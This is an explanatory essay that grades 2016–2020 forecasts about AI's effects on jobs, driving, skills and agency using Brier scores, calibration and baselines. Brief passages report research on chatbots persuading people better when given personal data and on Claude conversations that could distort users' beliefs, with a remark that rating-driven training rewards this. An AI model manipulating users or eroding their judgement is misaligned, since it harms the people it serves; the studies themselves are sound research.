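# How predictions made in 2016–2020 about AI's effects on society turned out

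## What was predicted, and how a prediction can be scored

Between about 2016 and 2020, researchers, economists, consultants, company executives and journalists published many predictions about how artificial intelligence (AI) would affect society. AI here means software that does things once thought to require a human mind, such as recognising a face or translating a sentence. The forecasters wrote about how many jobs machines would replace, when cars would drive themselves, what would happen to doctors, and whether the public could still trust what it saw and read. Many of their deadlines have now passed, but the predictions are hard to grade because few forecasters wrote them to be checked later.

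### The advances behind the forecasts

The technical cause of the wave was deep learning, a method in which a program learns from examples by adjusting the connections in a many-layered network of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons. In 2012 a deep-learning program won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and others soon did better. The best error rate in the contest fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, against about 5% for people, according to *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the US National Science and Technology Council, a White House body. The council attributed the progress to large data sets, better learning methods that used the data, and computers fast enough to run those methods, with each factor building on the others. It also said the pace had surprised experts.

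In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one at Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* reports that more than 200 million people watched, and puts the win "a decade before experts thought possible". Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, had described it in the same way in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) on the day the match ended. Both are therefore the winner's account of what other people had expected. But the claim caught the mood, which matters because people were deciding what to expect next just after watching a milestone arrive early.

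Earlier progress in AI, by contrast, had sometimes been slower than predicted. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay humans at chess within a decade. It took forty years, as the National Science and Technology Council noted.

Forecasters of the time also thought of AI systems as specialised tools, each of which took years of research to build for one task. A panel of seventeen experts convened by Stanford University took this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The general-purpose language models that reached the public with ChatGPT in late 2022 do not fit it. A forecast from 2017 could therefore come true through a technology that its author had never considered.

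### Who made the predictions, and about what

Expert panels like Stanford's were one source of predictions. Another was the expert canvassing, in which an organisation invites many chosen experts to answer broad questions in their own words, without claiming that they represent anyone else. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans* (Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger, 2018) gathered 979 such answers for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and Elon University. Other researchers asked for numbers. A 2016 survey, for example, asked AI researchers to give dates and probabilities for milestones. Economists rated occupations by how easily machines could do them. The most famous result, from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne in 2013, was that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. Consultancies projected jobs and growth for their clients, carmakers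 and technology companies announced launch dates, and governments commissioned reports. The press repeated all of these predictions, usually in a shorter and more dramatic form.

Most of these predictions concern jobs, medicine, autonomy or misinformation. "Autonomy" had two unrelated meanings. When the Stanford panel wrote that "autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace", it meant vehicles that drive without a human. When Anderson and colleagues asked whether AI would "lessen human autonomy and agency" by 2030, they meant people's control over their own lives. Both can increase together, as they do for a blind passenger in a driverless taxi. A regulator can count driverless trips, but nobody keeps an official measure of how much control people have over their own lives.

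### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

No outcome could show the prediction "AI will soon transform translation" to be false. An invented example of a prediction that can be scored is "By the end of 2024, German firms will employ at least 20% fewer translators than in 2017; probability 60%." It specifies an event (a fall of at least 20%), a date, a population (translators employed by German firms) and a probability. Even people with opposing views could look up the employment figures and agree on whether the event happened.

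Long-range forecasts are seldom precise enough to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed old forecasting exercises for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to learn how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be, and concluded that the exercises provided little evidence. Some of the forecasts were clear, such as one from 1980 that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000. Others were too vague, such as one from 1964 that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Another 1964 forecast, that a central data store would have "wide access" by 1991, came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Hardly any of the forecasters stated their confidence except in words such as "likely".

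The AI forecasts of 2016 have the same problem. In December 2016, White House economists and advisers following up the council's work predicted that AI would create wealth, but wrote that "that growth will not be costless" and that workers would need different skills. This forecast gives the direction of change but not its size, and it is hard to imagine an economy that would contradict it.

### Capability, adoption and effect

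A capability claim is a forecast that a machine will be able to do something. An adoption claim is a forecast of whether, and how widely, people or firms will use it. An effect claim is a forecast of what that use will do to society. Forecasters often combined the three. In two consecutive sentences, the Stanford panel made three predictions, any of which could be wrong even if the others were right: self-driving transport would become commonplace (adoption), cars would drive better than people (capability), and city-dwellers would own fewer cars and live further from work (effect).

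Suppose a forecaster writes in 2017 that by 2022 a program will mark school essays as reliably as an experienced teacher, that by 2024 most secondary schools will use it, and that by 2025 teachers will therefore work five hours less a week. The program arrives in 2021, and by 2024 some 60% of schools have it. But teachers now set twice as many essays and spend the time they save on marking going through the results with pupils, so their week is as long as before. The forecaster was right about the program's ability and its spread but wrong about its effect on working hours, and avoiding that mistake would have required more knowledge of schools rather than of software.

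Effect claims are also less likely to come true because they depend on several steps. Suppose the forecaster gives the capability an 80% chance, adoption a 50% chance if the capability arrives, and the shorter week a 40% chance if schools adopt it. The chance that all three happen is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 16%. Someone can therefore be confident about a technology and still have good reason to doubt any particular prediction about its effects.

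A review by the research organisation Epoch AI found that most methods for predicting job automation measure what AI could do in principle and leave out cost, regulation and the reorganising of work. Only the surveys of experts gave dates. The other methods ranked tasks or occupations, and the rankings made specifically for AI hardly agreed. Even in the best-matched pair, one measure explained just 8% of the variation in the other. A high place in such a ranking, often called an exposure score, is at most a capability claim, though many readers took it for a forecast of unemployment.

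### Brier scores, calibration and baselines

Where a forecaster does give probabilities, there is a standard way to mark them. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for the US Weather Bureau, where Glenn Brier worked. In its usual modern form, for events that either happen or do not, the Brier score is

BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. It is the average squared gap between what the forecaster thought and what occurred, so lower is better. Here are three forecasts:

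| Event | Probability given | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | happened (1) | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| B | 0.7 | did not happen (0) | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| C | 0.2 | did not happen (0) | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.54, nearly all of it from event B, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of 0.18. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who says 50% to everything scores 0.25.

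Squaring the gap has a useful consequence, which is that bluffing does not pay. Had the same forecaster rounded everything to certainty (1, 1 and 0), the score would have been 0.33. The point holds in general. If you believe that something has a 70% chance and say so, your expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If you claim to be certain, it is 0.30. Brier wrote that forecasters who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them were fooling nobody but themselves. (Brier's original formula adds up the gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double the modern figure.)

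Calibration is a separate test. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts this way and found that the forecasters were overconfident. When they put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only about half the time. The test needs many forecasts to be reliable. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made five forecasts about AI at roughly 80% and five harder ones at roughly 20%. Good calibration would mean about four hits in the first group and one in the second, but with groups of five, luck could easily produce three or five hits in the first.

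A good forecast also needs more than calibration. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A score therefore needs a baseline, a simple rival forecast that a good one should beat. Brier's worked example had ten forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale, against 0.42 for saying 30% every time. The gap between the two scores is the evidence of skill, and we could have learned little from the 0.19 alone.

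The natural baseline for a social forecast is that past trends continue. If an occupation has shrunk by 2% a year for two decades, predicting that it will be smaller in ten years takes no insight into AI. Muehlhauser points out that anyone can build a good record by forecasting only easy things, so scores on different topics are hard to compare. Some tournaments used questions with fixed answer options, so the organisers could calculate what random guessing would have scored. This was seldom possible for the older long-range forecasting exercises.

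Some recent forecasts of AI capability meet the standard. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey that asked people to predict scores on named tests by the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The starting score was 2%, or 24% after OpenAI's o3 model, so a forecast of no change would have missed by more than 16 points, compared with 0.7 for the median forecast. Nothing comparable exists for most of the claims about society made between 2016 and 2020.

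### The grades

Since most of those claims carry no probability, a Brier score is rarely possible, and a verbal grade has to do. There are five:

- **Right:** the event happened by the date, at roughly the size forecast, and for roughly the reason given.
- **Partly right:** some parts of the forecast came true and others did not, or the direction was right and the size or the cause clearly off.
- **Wrong:** the date passed without the event, or things moved the other way.
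- **Not yet due:** the date lies ahead and events have not settled the matter early.
- **Too vague to score:** reasonable readings of the wording lead to opposite verdicts. If every reasonable reading gives the same verdict, a loosely worded forecast can still get a grade.

Each grade reflects whether the forecast was right about direction, size, timing and cause. Simon's chess forecast was right about direction but thirty years off on timing. It counts as wrong because the date was most of its content; predicting only that computers would one day beat people at chess would have been much safer and much less interesting. A forecast gets no credit for direction alone if the baseline pointed the same way. Cause matters most for forecasts about jobs. If a forecaster predicted that AI would shrink an industry's workforce by a tenth, and a recession did it instead, the number is right but the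 forecast is at best partly right.

Forecasts that give probabilities can only be graded fairly as a set. If someone gives each of many events a 70% chance, about three in ten should fail to happen, so a single failure doesn't mean the forecaster made a mistake.

### What can distort the grading

The forecasts people remember are a poor sample of the forecasts people made, because extreme numbers spread more widely than cautious paragraphs. In the Pew canvassing, 63% of respondents were hopeful that most people would be better off in 2030, and 37% thought they would not be. Kelleher (2018) covered the results in Fortune under the headline *37% of Tech Experts Worry Artificial Intelligence Will Make Humanity Worse* and left the majority for the text. The Stanford panel had already complained in 2016 about "the more fantastic predictions for AI in the popular press". Muehlhauser saw the same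 habit in arguments about forecasting itself, where those who think it works list a few old predictions that look prescient and those who think it hopeless list a few that were badly wrong. The remedy is to grade every claim in a source, including the dull ones.

Hindsight can make us score vague predictions too generously, because once we know what happened, the wording seems to have meant exactly that. Even when a prediction is carefully worded, the marking rule can change the result. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits get half credit.

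Some predictions can't be fully scored yet because their deadlines haven't passed. A forecast that something will happen by a given year can be proved right early, but it can't be proved wrong until that year is over. The Stanford panel and the Pew canvassing both looked to 2030, so the panel's expectation that traffic jams and parking problems would become obsolete could still come true, though that may look unlikely in 2026. The reverse applies to forecasts that something will not happen. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council judged it "very unlikely" that machines would match humans' general intelligence within twenty years. That forecast could be proved wrong at any time before late 2036, but it can't be proved right until then.

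Warnings are even harder to score, because people may act on them and prevent the harm. If an engineer says that a dam will burst and the town repairs it, the dam's survival does not show that the engineer was mistaken. Many of the predictions about jobs, surveillance and propaganda were warnings of this kind, and the people who made them hoped to be wrong. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who sat on the Stanford panel, told Anderson and colleagues that the right question was "What will we choose to do?" and that neither the good outcome nor the bad one was inevitable. This reasoning could excuse almost any failed warning, so a warning deserves the benefit of the doubt only if someone can identify a law, product change or campaign that came after it and plausibly stopped the harm. Otherwise, it counts as wrong like any other failed forecast.

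## Expert canvassings by Pew Research Center and Elon University

Brynjolfsson gave that answer in the tenth round of a series in which Pew Research Center and Elon University ask experts about the future of the internet. Two rounds bear most directly on AI and society. The sixth produced Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014) and looked ahead to employment in 2025. The tenth, in 2018, asked whether people would be better off in 2030. (A 2017 canvassing dealt with online misinformation.)

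### How the canvassings worked

For the 2014 round, the organisers invited more than 12,000 people, and 1,896 answered the question about AI and jobs. The invitees were experts listed during earlier rounds, subscribers to mailing lists for internet researchers and political scientists, and recipients of Pew's own mailings. In 2018 the organisers invited more than 10,000 people and 979 answered, according to Pew Research Center's *About this canvassing of experts* (2018). A few invitees also passed the link on to others. On both forms, people chose between two answers and had space to explain their choice.

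The respondents were not a random sample, so the percentages describe only the people who replied, as Pew warned both times. About half of them stayed anonymous, and most were experts on the internet. In 2014, 19% called themselves research scientists, 10% were authors, editors or journalists, and 33% chose "other". A few economists took part, such as Google's Hal Varian, but the organisers did not seek out people who study labour markets.

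The forms also didn't ask for probabilities. If 48% of people vote yes, that doesn't mean the event has a 48% chance, or even that the voters think so. The vote would be the same if the yes voters all put the chance at 51% and the no voters at 49%, in which case they hardly disagree, or if each side were certain.

### Would AI displace more jobs than it created by 2025?

In 2014, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked experts whether AI applications and robots would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". 48% said yes and 52% said no.

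US payroll employment rose from about 137 million when the experts answered to about 158 million at the end of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the unemployment rate fell from about 7% to under 5%. (The question named no country, but 84% of the respondents lived in North America.) Respondents who expected a visible collapse of work by 2025 were therefore wrong. One of them, an innovation director, thought job losses would overtake job creation as early as 2020 and that social unrest would follow.

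Read literally, though, the question is about the jobs that AI and robots themselves destroyed and created, which no statistic records. Suppose translation software lets an exporter do without four translators, and cheaper translation then helps it sell in two more countries, so it hires six salespeople. The payroll would show two extra jobs, but not how many of the six salespeople the firm would have hired anyway. Nobody could work this out for a whole economy over a period that included a pandemic. In 2014, a computer scientist at Princeton predicted that the new jobs would be diffuse and hard to trace back to robots.

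The literal question is therefore too vague to score. On total employment, "no" was right, but it deserves little credit because someone who had never heard of AI could have given the same answer by extending the trend. The vote also didn't help readers who wanted a forecast. If "no" is counted as correct and each vote is treated as a statement of certainty, "yes" voters get a Brier score of 1 and "no" voters get 0, for an average of 0.48. A forecast of 50% would have scored better, at 0.25.

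The vote also grouped together people who agreed on very little. Rob Atkinson, who ran a technology think tank, voted no because automation lowers prices, which raises demand and so creates jobs. Christopher Wilkinson, a retired European Union official, voted no because he expected AI to remain "a niche" that didn't affect most people. Enormous progress in AI would contradict Wilkinson's forecast but not necessarily Atkinson's. Others who voted no put their trust in regulation or in work that only humans could do. Pew also quoted John Markoff of the New York Times on this side, although he complained that the form left out the answer he believed in, "too hard to predict".

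The yes answers were just as mixed. Jeremy Epstein of the research institute SRI International expected the net loss of jobs to be "fairly small". Oscar Gandy, a communications scholar, was sure that the answer was yes if "displaced" included replacement by worse-paid jobs, which is a different question from whether the total number of jobs would fall.

Some respondents on the losing side understood the technology better than many on the winning side. An unnamed software engineer expected AI to pass adult reading comprehension tests by 2020 and to surprise people by 2025. In January 2018, programs from Microsoft and Alibaba matched the human score on SQuAD, a Stanford University test with questions about Wikipedia passages. Every answer on SQuAD is a phrase in the passage, which makes it easier than a reading exam for adults, so the 2020 prediction was only partly right. The predicted surprise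 came in late 2022, with ChatGPT. Michael Glassman of Ohio State University, by contrast, wrote that people would be surprised by how limited AI was. The vote shares do not show which of these two forecasts deserved more weight.

Critics noticed the weakness of the exercise immediately. Robohub's *Finally somebody debunks the Pew Research Center's...* (2014) repeated the view of Erik Sofge, a writer for Popular Science, that the debate about a robot economy was "nothing more than a wild guess". That is a fair description of the vote but too harsh on the written answers, which ranged from fantasy to forecasts that hold up well.

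### Would most people be better off in 2030?

In 2018, Pew and Elon asked experts to choose between two futures. In one, AI would "enhance human capacities and empower them", and most people would be better off than in 2018. In the other, AI would reduce people's autonomy and agency so much that most would not be better off. Among those who chose one, 63% chose the first and 37% the second, while another 25 people chose neither.

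Elon University stated the result more strongly than Anderson and colleagues, who called the 63% "hopeful". *Elon's Imagining the Internet Center & Pew Research Center release new study* says the same people "predicted" the better outcome, and it opens by reporting that experts say AI will make most people better off. Being hopeful about an outcome is different from predicting it, and the 63% were a majority of an opt-in group, not of experts in general.

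The forecast is for 2030, and it will be hard to settle even then. "Better off" could mean income, health, freedom or happiness, and one can improve while another gets worse. Even if all of them improve, someone will have to separate AI's contribution from that of other causes, such as new vaccines or cheap solar power. Whether more people in most countries rate their lives highly in 2030 than did in 2018 is a question with a clear answer, but the answer would not show whether AI was responsible.

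The two options also don't exclude each other. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, was confident that AI would both make people more capable and reduce their autonomy. Panagiotis Metaxas, a computer scientist at Wellesley College, thought that most people would be materially better off in a world where the desire for democracy was dying and governments used propaganda to hide inequality. His prediction fits the words "better off", but it would be odd to call it optimistic. Neither option expresses the view of Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts, who put the chance that AI would leave everyone worse off at under 50% but added that the harm could be so large that the world might be worse in expectation.

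Most respondents on both sides had worries, which Anderson and colleagues sorted under five headings:

- **Human agency:** people hand decisions about their lives to systems that they neither understand nor control.
- **Data abuse:** companies and governments use AI for profit or power, with surveillance as the means.
- **Job loss:** automation widens economic divides and leads to upheaval.
- **Dependence:** people who lean on machines lose the ability to think, act and deal with others unaided.
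- **Mayhem:** autonomous weapons, cybercrime and propaganda do serious damage.

These forecasts differ a good deal in how much they predict. Companies and governments already controlled most AI tools in 2018, so a forecaster who expected no change would have been right about that. The forecast that people would become dependent on AI is better, because researchers can test for dependence by taking the tool away and seeing how people manage.

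### Grading the written answers

In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, Judith Donath, who studies online social life at Harvard University, wrote one of the most detailed answers. She expected that by 2030 bots would help children with homework, run meetings at work and write many of our messages. People would consider a bot confidant "essential for psychological well-being" and would ask it for advice on everything from clothes to marriage.

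The homework prediction has already come true, though in Donath's version parents arrange the help, and in practice children mostly went to the bots themselves. In a 2024 Pew survey of American teenagers, 26% had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, twice the share of a year earlier. The prediction about messages also looks right. Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* that by late 2024 language models had helped to write about 18% of the text in consumers' financial complaints and up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases.

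Donath was right that more people would use AI as a confidant, though the date set for the stronger version of the prediction has not yet arrived. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, 2026) reports on a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. A third is a large share for something that barely existed in 2018, but it is still far from "essential", and young people are probably the keenest users. Software now takes the minutes at meetings, but people still run them.

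Donath also warned that bots with access to personal data would "far surpass" humans at persuasion, on behalf of whoever controlled them. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either a person or OpenAI's GPT-4 model. When the model had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the cases where there was a difference. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage. Donath was right about the role of personal data, but "far surpass" is stronger than this result supports.

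Donath had also answered in 2014, correctly predicting that by 2025 people online would often find it difficult to tell a person from a program. Jones and Bergen report in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that judges in five-minute text chats took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Donath was wrong in expecting robots to stock shelves, bag groceries and do much of the cleaning and delivery by 2025, and scripted agents to handle nearly all customer service.

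Paul Saffo, a forecaster who taught at Stanford University, rejected the terms of the 2014 question. He wrote that the largest effect would be on "the jobs never created to begin with", so people should worry less about losing a job than about never being offered one. James Hendler, a computer scientist, made a related prediction in 2018, that white-collar jobs would disappear mainly because fewer people could do the same amount of work. Saffo gave no number, but a 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US provides some support. It traced a shortfall of American white-collar jobs to people never being hired, with AI as a possible cause. Saffo's grade is partly right, because the hiring pattern fits his prediction but the cause remains unproven.

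Picking answers like these can easily make a canvassing look prescient. Each remaining case is therefore a forecast by a named person about something outsiders can check, and another named person in the same canvassing took the opposite view. This still leaves some choice over which cases to include, but every correct forecast appears next to the less accurate one.

| Subject and deadline | Expected more change | Expected less change |
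|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars, 2025 | Vint Cerf: "very likely". **Too vague to score** | Doc Searls: too early for large numbers, except perhaps in a few places. **Right** |
| Professional drivers, 2025 | Stowe Boyd: the end of taxi and truck drivers. **Wrong** | Henning Schulzrinne: software takes over parts of the driving, and drivers keep their jobs. **Right** |
| Restaurants, 2025 | Tom Folkes: 3D printing replaces food workers. **Wrong** | Fred Hapgood: a human still waits on you. **Right** |
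| Working hours, 2025 | Hal Varian: the working week keeps getting shorter. **Wrong** | Daren Brabham: a life of leisure is a "sci-fi fantasy". **Right** |
| AI's capabilities and influence, 2030 | Sanjiv Das: search programs that reason, ask questions and write analyses, "well before 2030". **Right** | Frank Feather: no major widespread effects. **Wrong** |

Cerf, a vice president at Google, predicted "self-driving cars" without saying whether he meant that some would exist or that they would be common. By 2025 driverless taxis carried paying passengers in a handful of American and Chinese cities, so he was right only if he meant that some would exist. In the same answer he correctly predicted that Google search would become a dialogue. Google launched a conversational search mode in 2025, though an executive has an advantage when forecasting his own company's product.

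Boyd, a technology analyst, made the most colourful of the failed predictions. Boyd expected that by 2025 no teenager would deliver a pizza, small urban farms with robotic vehicles would be the norm, and robotic sex partners would be commonplace. Robohub pointed out that the last prediction drew disproportionate headlines for a single sentence. Boyd answered again in 2018, predicting that unrest over AI and jobs would force governments to regulate by the mid-2020s, but that unrest didn't happen.

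Varian expected the workweek, which had fallen over centuries from about 70 hours to 37, to keep shrinking and so keep the number of jobs steady. But the long decline had already weakened. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American private-sector employees averaged a little over 34 hours a week in late 2013 and still did in 2025.

Das, a professor of data science and finance, described programs that would find out why a user wanted some information, ask questions to refine the search, write up the results with a chosen slant and discuss the user's own saved files. Products on sale by 2025 did all of this. OpenAI's deep research tool asks clarifying questions before it searches the web and writes a report. Feather's forecast ran to 2030 but has already failed if 800 million people using a single chatbot each week, the figure OpenAI reported in October 2025, counts as widespread.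 The entrepreneur Daniel Berninger went further than Feather and expected another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, well before 2030. That could still happen, but it would have to begin soon.

The people who expected less change did better in the first four rows and worse in the last. The first four rows are mostly about moving things in the physical world, or about habits and institutions. The last is about language software, which can reach hundreds of millions of people without new vehicles or laws. Five disagreements are too few to establish a general rule, but Donath's record shows the same split.

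### Has reliance on AI weakened skills and agency?

Charles Ess, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, wrote in 2018 that convenience "almost always comes at the cost of deskilling". Others feared that people would lose the ability to cope in an outage, or pointed to drivers who could no longer read a map. These forecasts run to 2030, but researchers have begun to test whether convenience leads to deskilling.

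*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) compared nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey who practised mathematics with or without AI, then took an exam without it. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without one, but 17% worse on the exam. A second version of the chatbot, which gave hints prepared by teachers and withheld the answers, raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the harm in the exam.

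Adults learning on the job can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant then averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those without. The assistant didn't make the programmers significantly faster either. Participants who asked it for explanations as well as code tended to score better.

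Both experiments show people failing to acquire a skill. Ess's word, deskilling, suggests losing a skill they already have, and there is less evidence of that. The best-known case comes from *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). At four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced an AI detection tool, and in 22.4% afterwards. This is the sort of result Ess would have predicted, but the study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop.

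Longer trials in education have had conflicting results. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026), Liu and colleagues found that access to an AI tutor at an American university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, compared with other sections of the same course. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports a gain of 0.26 standard deviations in mathematics after eight weeks of teacher-led use of the company's tutor. The trials differ in country, age group and software, so they can't show why their results differ. But the gain in Sierra Leone rules out the simplest version of the 2018 worry, that relying on a machine always makes people less capable. The grade for dependence so far is partly right, because AI can weaken particular skills but much depends on how people use it.

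Several respondents also expected AI to isolate people. The sociologist Aneesh Aneesh thought that losing face-to-face contact was "almost guaranteed" to produce loneliness. In the Gallup study, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but about 93% of everyone surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship. A survey at a single point in time can't show whether chatbots made people lonely or lonely people turned to chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people were randomly assigned to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used the chatbot most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so the trial doesn't settle the direction of cause either.

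Agency is the hardest of these concerns to measure. The writer Baratunde Thurston predicted in 2018 that by 2030 an algorithm would choose our breakfast, our morning workout and our route to work. Algorithms already often choose the route, and few drivers would call that a loss of freedom. It would be more worrying if people handed over their judgement on personal matters. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as when someone asks the chatbot to decide what to do about a partner and accepts the answer whole. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though the rate was higher for relationships and lifestyle, and it rose over time. The researchers, some of whom worked at Anthropic, could see the potential for harm in a transcript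 but usually not what the person did next.

People now use chatbots so much that even one in a thousand conversations is a large number. Users also rated the conversations with this potential higher than others. An anonymous respondent in 2018 described the loss of control as a trade that people would make for "near-instant, low-friction convenience", and a company that trains its models to earn high ratings has a reason to keep offering that trade.

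## Surveys that asked AI researchers for dates and probabilities

The Pew canvassings drew on a loose mixture of people and did not require anyone to give a probability, which limited their value as forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a survey that avoided both problems. In May and June 2016, two months after AlphaGo's win, the team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 of them (21%) replied.

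People with strong views are more likely to answer a survey, so the organisers left the subject out of the invitation and offered a payment. They also compared the respondents with a sample of the researchers who hadn't replied. The respondents were somewhat more junior, with an average of 8.6 years in the field against 11.1, and had been cited less often. This probably had little effect on the dates, because neither seniority nor citations was related to when a respondent expected human-level AI.

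### What the researchers predicted

The survey covered 32 narrow tasks, four occupations, and the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A narrow task counted as feasible if a leading, well-funded lab could build a system to do it within a year. The narrow-task forecasts are therefore only about capability, and one can come true even if no lab chooses to build the system.

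Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance within five years, 50% within ten and 90% within twenty. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

| Task or occupation | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 |
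| Truck driver | 2027 |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 |
| Write a New York Times best-seller | 2049 |
| Surgeon | 2053 |
| Mathematical research | 2059 |
| Every task | 2061 |
| Every occupation | 2138 |

These dates look more precise than they are. Each respondent saw only four of the 32 tasks, so the date for mathematical research comes from 31 people, all of them machine learning researchers, not mathematicians. The dates also depend on how the answers are combined. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and averaging them both involve judgement.

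### How the wording changed the dates

The last two rows of the table contradict each other. Respondents predicted that full automation of jobs would come 77 years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Since jobs consist of tasks, full automation of jobs should come no later than machines that can do every task.

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of the two questions, so no one answered both. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account of the results, reports that the median respondent asked about tasks gave a 10% chance that machines could do all of them within 20 years, while the median respondent asked about occupations gave 0.01%.

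The gap appeared again in a larger survey in 2023. Its cause is unknown, but Grace, Stewart and colleagues suggested several explanations in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). People who got the occupations question had first given dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and thinking about these jobs may have made them more cautious. Some may also have been estimating when employers would replace the workers, although they had been told to ignore adoption.

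The form of the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents named the year by which there would be a given probability that AI could do a task, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. Both answers describe the same belief, so they should agree. But in the medians that AI Impacts published, respondents who named years gave 28 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance within ten years, while those who gave probabilities did so for only 16. For writing a song good enough for the American Top 40, the first group gave an even chance in ten years, and the second group gave a 27.5% chance.

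Opinions also varied by region. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected it to take 30 years for machines to be able to do every task, while those who had taken theirs in North America expected it to take 74. Yet more than half the respondents thought they didn't disagree much with the typical AI researcher.

This one survey could be quoted as predicting that AI would surpass humans at everything by 2061, or that automating all jobs would take until 2138. Neither date deserves much weight, and the researchers' predictions about narrow tasks are a better test of them because many of the dates they gave for those tasks have passed.

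### Scoring the first six years

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, scored the forecasts for the 32 narrow tasks, using the answers of respondents who had named years. Levermore did this in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because "feasible" allows a lab up to a year to build the system, Levermore treated anything labs had publicly achieved by then as feasible a year earlier, and scored the forecasts of what would be feasible five and a half years after the survey.

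Levermore judged that labs had achieved ten of the tasks. The respondents' probabilities added up to about nine, so their forecast of the overall pace was nearly right. Their Brier score was 0.19.

That is better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time, but a fairer baseline is a forecaster who knows roughly how many tasks will succeed and nothing about which ones. Such a forecaster would give every task a probability of 10/32, or 31%. The score is then

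(10/32) × (1 − 10/32) ≈ 0.215

and the researchers' 0.19 is about 12% lower. This baseline uses hindsight, since nobody in 2016 knew that the count would be ten. In this case the hindsight makes almost no difference. If we give every task the researchers' own average probability, about 29%, the score is still 0.215. Their advantage came from knowing something about which tasks would arrive first. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, the score rose to 0.31.

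A lead of 12% on 32 tasks is fragile, though. If Levermore wrongly marked as unmet one task that the researchers had given a 10% chance, correcting that verdict would add 0.025 to their score and cut their lead over the baseline to about 5%. Many verdicts were close calls, and Levermore thought the true number of achieved tasks could be anywhere from 7 to 15.

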